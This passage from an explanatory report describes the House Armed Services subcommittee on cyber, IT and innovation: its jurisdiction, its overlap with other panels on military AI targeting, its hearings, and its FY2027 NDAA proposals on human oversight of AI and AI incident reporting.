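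Khanna is the obvious candidate for chair after four years as ranking member, but he may run for president in 2028. Porter (2026) reports in *Dem Star's Allies Fire 2028 Starting Gun Days After Rout* that his allies began preparing for a bid within days of the election. He could chair the subcommittee while campaigning, but he would have less time for it. The party balance will probably shift. If the subcommittee keeps 19 seats and divides them in proportion to the House, Democrats would have about 11 and Republicans about eight.

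The clearest sign of a change to Rule 4 is the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), issued the day after the election. Smith wants to bring back the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, which the committee abolished in 2019. His proposed subjects for oversight include the war against Iran, military strikes in the Caribbean and Latin America, and Pentagon contracts that may reflect favoritism. He did not mention the cyber subcommittee, artificial intelligence or cyber operations.

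A revived oversight subcommittee would be the eighth, unless the committee merged or dropped another. Reuniting the cyber and intelligence subcommittees would free a place, but there is no sign that Smith intends this. He created both panels and agreed to keep them in 2023 and 2025. The committee could also ask the House to authorize an eighth subcommittee, since the House has set the number before. If the new oversight panel, like the old one, cannot draft legislation, it could investigate a software contract, but the cyber subcommittee would still write its portion of the NDAA.

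The name is harder to predict. The committee renamed the subcommittee or its predecessor after each of the last three changes of House majority, in 2011, 2019 and 2023, but it kept the Terrorism panel's title when Democrats took the majority in 2007.

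## What the jurisdiction covers and how it has been used

The cyber subcommittee has jurisdiction over nine subjects under the current rules of the House Armed Services Committee. It handles policy, programs and accounts for six of them, so it can propose both the rules the Pentagon follows and the spending Congress authorizes. It handles only policy for the other three.

The table gives an example of each. Several come from the subcommittee's May 2026 proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

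| Subject | Jurisdiction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Policy, programs and accounts | The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI |
| Cyber security | Policy, programs and accounts | Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program that checks contractors' defenses |
| Cyber operations | Policy, programs and accounts | US Cyber Command's operations in foreign networks |
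| Cyber forces | Policy, programs and accounts | The teams of the Cyber Mission Force |
| Information technology | Policy, programs and accounts | The Pentagon's Top Secret computer networks |
| Science and technology | Policy, programs and accounts | DARPA |
| Acquisition of computer software | Policy only | Rules on which budget categories can pay for software |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Policy only | The Pentagon's 2020 Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy |
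| Electromagnetic warfare | Policy only | The Pentagon's directive on electronic warfare |

Software is an example of what a subcommittee can do with policy alone. Congress divides defense money into categories such as research, procurement, and operation and maintenance. These categories suit a tank better than software, which engineers keep rewriting. In 2026 the subcommittee proposed letting the Pentagon use money from any of the main categories at every stage of a software program's life. The change would affect all the department's software without setting any one program's budget.

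The broadest subject is science and technology. The subcommittee handles quantum computing and biotechnology as research, although Rule 4 names neither. Of the 17 sections it proposed for fiscal year 2027, ten concern research and development, six concern cyber, information technology and AI, and one concerns the defense industry. One of the research sections would require the Pentagon's research chief to review the military departments' science budgets each year and certify whether they were adequate. The Secretary of Defense would then have to tell Congress about any budget found inadequate.

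### Where the jurisdiction stops

The full committee keeps several subjects that border on the subcommittee's work, including ongoing military operations, the organization of the Defense Department, acquisition and industrial base policy, and technology transfer and export controls. A proposal to restrict sales of AI chips to China would therefore go to the full committee, even though the subcommittee covers AI.

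Other subcommittees oversee most of the machines that run the software. Tactical Air and Land Forces covers fighter aircraft and ground vehicles, Seapower and Projection Forces covers ships and bombers, and Strategic Forces covers nuclear weapons, missile defense and most of space. Intelligence and Special Operations covers the intelligence that AI systems analyze.

The committee does not seem to apply these limits strictly when it assembles the NDAA. Rule 4 reserves the Defense Department's organization for the full committee, but in its 2026 text the cyber subcommittee proposed that the Secretary of Defense review and, where necessary, reorganize responsibility for cybersecurity across the department. It also proposed opening the Industrial Base Fund to biotechnology, although industrial base policy belongs to the full committee too. The full committee loses little by letting a subcommittee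 draft such sections, since it votes on the whole bill.

The limit on money is firmer because the appropriations committees provide the funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the year, including funds for research and buying equipment. The armed forces operated for all of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding, even though Congress had passed an NDAA for that year.

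### Who would oversee an AI targeting system

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to search drone and satellite images and recommend targets. When the military uses such a system in a war, six subcommittees and the full committee could each claim jurisdiction over part of it under Rule 4.

| Part of the system or its use | Panel with the best claim | Subject in Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
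| Research on the algorithm | Cyber subcommittee | Science and technology |
| Buying and updating the system | Cyber subcommittee | Artificial intelligence |
| Rules on how closely a person must check a recommendation | Cyber subcommittee | Artificial intelligence |
| Intelligence files on the target | Intelligence and Special Operations | Military intelligence |
| Satellites that take the images | Strategic Forces | Space |
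| Training of the operators | Readiness | Training |
| A missile that a destroyer fires | Seapower and Projection Forces | Ship-launched weapons |
| A bomb that a fighter drops | Tactical Air and Land Forces | Air-launched weapons |
| The strike itself and the conduct of the war | Full committee | Ongoing military operations |

If the system recommended the wrong building, the responsible subcommittee would depend on the cause. The cyber subcommittee would handle an algorithm that misread an image, and Intelligence and Special Operations would handle an outdated intelligence file. Members might not know the cause until they had investigated, so the full committee is the natural place to start.

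Human oversight of AI in decisions about the use of force is the most contested part of the jurisdiction. In its 2026 text, the cyber subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, and extend them to AI systems that only "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions. The new policies would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and records that investigators can audit. The full committee could also claim jurisdiction over this question, either as defense policy or as part of an ongoing war.

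Other parts of Congress can also take testimony on military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on it on September 16, 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that the person who approves a strike often lacks the time or information to challenge the system's recommendation. A rule that only requires human approval would not solve that problem, so the details of the subcommittee's proposal matter.

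### From a hearing to a law

Members gather material for the NDAA at hearings and briefings, many of them in the spring. Under Rule 6, the committee chair refers a bill either to a subcommittee or directly to the full committee, and can take it back from a subcommittee with a majority vote of the full committee. The cyber subcommittee cannot, then, block a bill that the chair and a majority of the committee want. Once a subcommittee has approved a text, the full committee must wait three calendar days before considering it, unless a majority waives the delay.

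For years, each subcommittee met in public to vote on its mark, its proposed portion of the annual defense bill. These meetings rarely lasted more than a few minutes, according to *House lawmakers cut back public hearings on annual defense bill* (Shane, 2024), and in 2024 the committee skipped them and went straight to a full committee session. The subcommittee's text for that session included a requirement for a Pentagon biotechnology roadmap at least every two years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024).

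In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee published the seven subcommittees' portions of the NDAA as "prints" alongside the chairman's mark. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* links to only one markup, by the full committee. Skipping the subcommittee vote saves little time, but it gives members one fewer public chance to discuss the text before the full committee takes up hundreds of amendments.

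The full committee often votes on related amendments as a group. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) includes a proposal by Ronny Jackson of Texas for a pilot program on technology that verifies who authorized a consequential action. It also includes a proposal by Jeff Crank of Colorado for the Pentagon's chief information officer to brief the committee on a review of the contractor certification program.

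Briefing requests like Crank's are common. In a similar package from July 2025, the House Armed Services Committee included Khanna's request for a briefing on whether the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies should cover more biotechnology firms. The committee usually puts such requests in the report that accompanies the Pentagon's annual authorization bill. The requests do not have the force of law, but the Pentagon usually complies because the committee writes that bill every year.

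After the committee votes, the House Rules Committee proposes terms for the floor debate. For the fiscal year 2026 bill, it allowed one hour of general debate, split between the parties. The Senate works on its own version, and negotiators from the two armed services committees usually settle the differences. Both chambers then vote on the common text and send it to the president.

### The July 2021 mark

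The subcommittee's first mark, for the fiscal year 2022 NDAA, is an example of this process. Breaking Defense's *Tech Innovation, Spectrum Strategy Among House Markup Priorities* (2021) described three of Langevin's priorities in the mark: faster adoption of new technology, more technical talent in the department, and full implementation of the Pentagon's 2020 spectrum strategy.

The subcommittee examined spectrum issues before marking up its text. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2022) records a hearing with outside experts in March 2021, a roundtable in May and a closed session with telecommunications companies in June. The markup followed on July 28. The subcommittee's jurisdiction over policy was enough for it to press the Pentagon to carry out its own strategy.

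The mark contained only part of Langevin's cyber agenda. He told Breaking Defense that he expected "several key cybersecurity priorities" in the chairman's mark, which Smith would release the following month. A subcommittee's mark may not reflect all of its members' influence on the bill, because they can also work through the chair.

The full committee approved the bill, H.R. 4350, on September 2, and the House passed it on September 23. The two armed services committees released a compromise text on December 7, and the president signed it as a different bill, S. 1605, on December 27. The change of bill makes individual provisions harder to trace. The committee wrote in its activity report that the subcommittee's hearings and briefings "directly informed" provisions in the final law, but it did not specify which hearings informed which provisions.

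### Meetings before and after the split

Smith and Langevin had wanted a separate subcommittee to give cyber and technology more attention. The meeting and hearing counts in the House Armed Services Committee's activity reports give a rough measure of that attention. In the 116th Congress, the Emerging Threats subcommittee held 32 of the 227 meetings and hearings, the most of any subcommittee.

For the 117th Congress, the House Armed Services Committee listed 26 formal events by the new cyber subcommittee: ten hearings, 11 closed or classified briefings, two roundtables, two markups and an organizational meeting. If the predecessor's total counts the same kinds of event, the new panel was nearly as busy, even though it had only part of the old portfolio.

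However, the earlier figure may leave out briefings. Without briefings and roundtables, the cyber subcommittee's total falls to 13. Its sister panel, Intelligence and Special Operations, held eight published hearings in the same Congress, and the two together held 18. The pandemic also disrupted meetings in 2020. The committee's overall total hardly changed, at 231, and it is unclear from the reports whether the split increased oversight of cyber and technology.

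Much of the subcommittee's work takes place in private. Seven of the 11 briefings concerned military operations in cyberspace, so a count of public hearings understates the attention members gave to cyber operations. The subcommittee discussed AI more openly, holding a joint hearing in March 2021 on the final recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and another in May 2022 on information technology, digital developments and AI.

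### Hearings on AI since 2023

The subcommittee held its first hearing under its new name on February 9, 2023, a week after the change. That hearing, *The Future of War* (House Armed Services Committee, 2023), examined whether the Pentagon was ready to deter and defeat adversaries. A month later, *Defense in a Digital Era* (House Armed Services Committee, 2023) covered AI, information technology and the Defense Department's security.

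On July 18, 2023, the subcommittee held a hearing on AI on the battlefield. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Gallagher chaired and three witnesses testified: Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI; Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank; and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot. Gallagher banned acronyms and jargon so that the public could follow. He said that AI could make war more destructive, that it could keep soldiers out of danger, or that machines could escape human control.

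Wang focused on competition with China. He wanted more AI spending, better testing, workforce training and new flagship projects, saying the Pentagon had started none since Maven. He also supported a central repository for the department's data, most of which he said went to waste. His company prepared data for the government and was building a platform to evaluate AI models, so it stood to gain from several of these measures.

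Kitchen said recent advances might be shifting the competition in America's favor, and suggested limiting Chinese cloud services. He also warned that AI would produce a flood of misinformation and make cyberattacks easier. Mahmoudian wanted the military to adopt AI faster but argued that developers too often treated ethics as an afterthought, and that poorly tested systems had harmed the people they were meant to help.

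The subcommittee could act on some of this advice more easily than on the rest. Its jurisdiction includes data, testing and ethics rules for military AI, but the full committee handles limits on Chinese access to technology. Witnesses also blamed slow procurement, according to C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023). The subcommittee's authority over procurement covers only software.

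Gallagher chaired another hearing in March 2024, on technology and AI for operations in the Department of Defense (House Armed Services Committee, *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations*, 2024). The subcommittee also covers AI in broader hearings on research. The opening statement at a hearing on the Pentagon's science, technology and innovation posture listed AI alongside quantum computing, autonomy, cyber and biotechnology (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*).

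Under Bacon, the subcommittee has held hearings on several related subjects. In 2025 it examined the final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and Bacon urged the Pentagon at the hearing to "catalyze" research, according to the House Armed Services Committee. In June 2025 it took up the Pentagon's relations with industry in *Industry Views on Partnership with the Department of Defense*. The American Legion's testimony addressed the same subject (DeJesus, 2025).

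On April 22, 2026, General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, and Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, testified about cyber forces. Govly's *Cyber Posture of the Department of Defense* (2026) summarizes their account of Cyber Command 2.0, an effort to give cyber personnel more specialized skills. None of these three hearings had AI in its title, and the subcommittee's main public work on AI in 2026 was its part of the NDAA.

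### AI and cyber in the fiscal year 2027 bill

One cyber provision in the subcommittee's 2026 text would expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring on weapon systems, which Section 228 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 set up. The House Armed Services Committee proposed adding at least three more weapon platforms, continuing the demonstration through September 2028, and testing whether the data could help commanders and maintenance crews. Congress often starts a program as a trial and expands it in a later NDAA.

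The subcommittee also proposed two measures on how the Pentagon runs its AI systems. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would set up a framework for approving and deploying new AI models quickly. A separate program would report, track, analyze and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in the department's AI, from development to use in the field. The second measure complements the first because faster deployment leaves less time to find faults beforehand.

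The reporting program was part of the bill that the full committee approved on June 4, 2026. MeriTalk credited the program to the subcommittee but used the subcommittee's 2021 title. The committee voted 44 to 12 after 14 hours of debate and about 900 amendments, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). Smith was among the Democrats who voted for the bill.

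By the time the bill reached the House floor, the war with Iran had become the main issue. The House passed it on July 22 by 216 to 212. Smith argued that supporting a defense bill now meant supporting the war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the bill to the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules, before sending it to the Senate.

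None of these disputes concerned AI incident reporting, but the program cannot become law through the NDAA unless Congress resolves them. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version. If Congress does not finish the NDAA before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will die, and supporters will have to propose the reporting program again.
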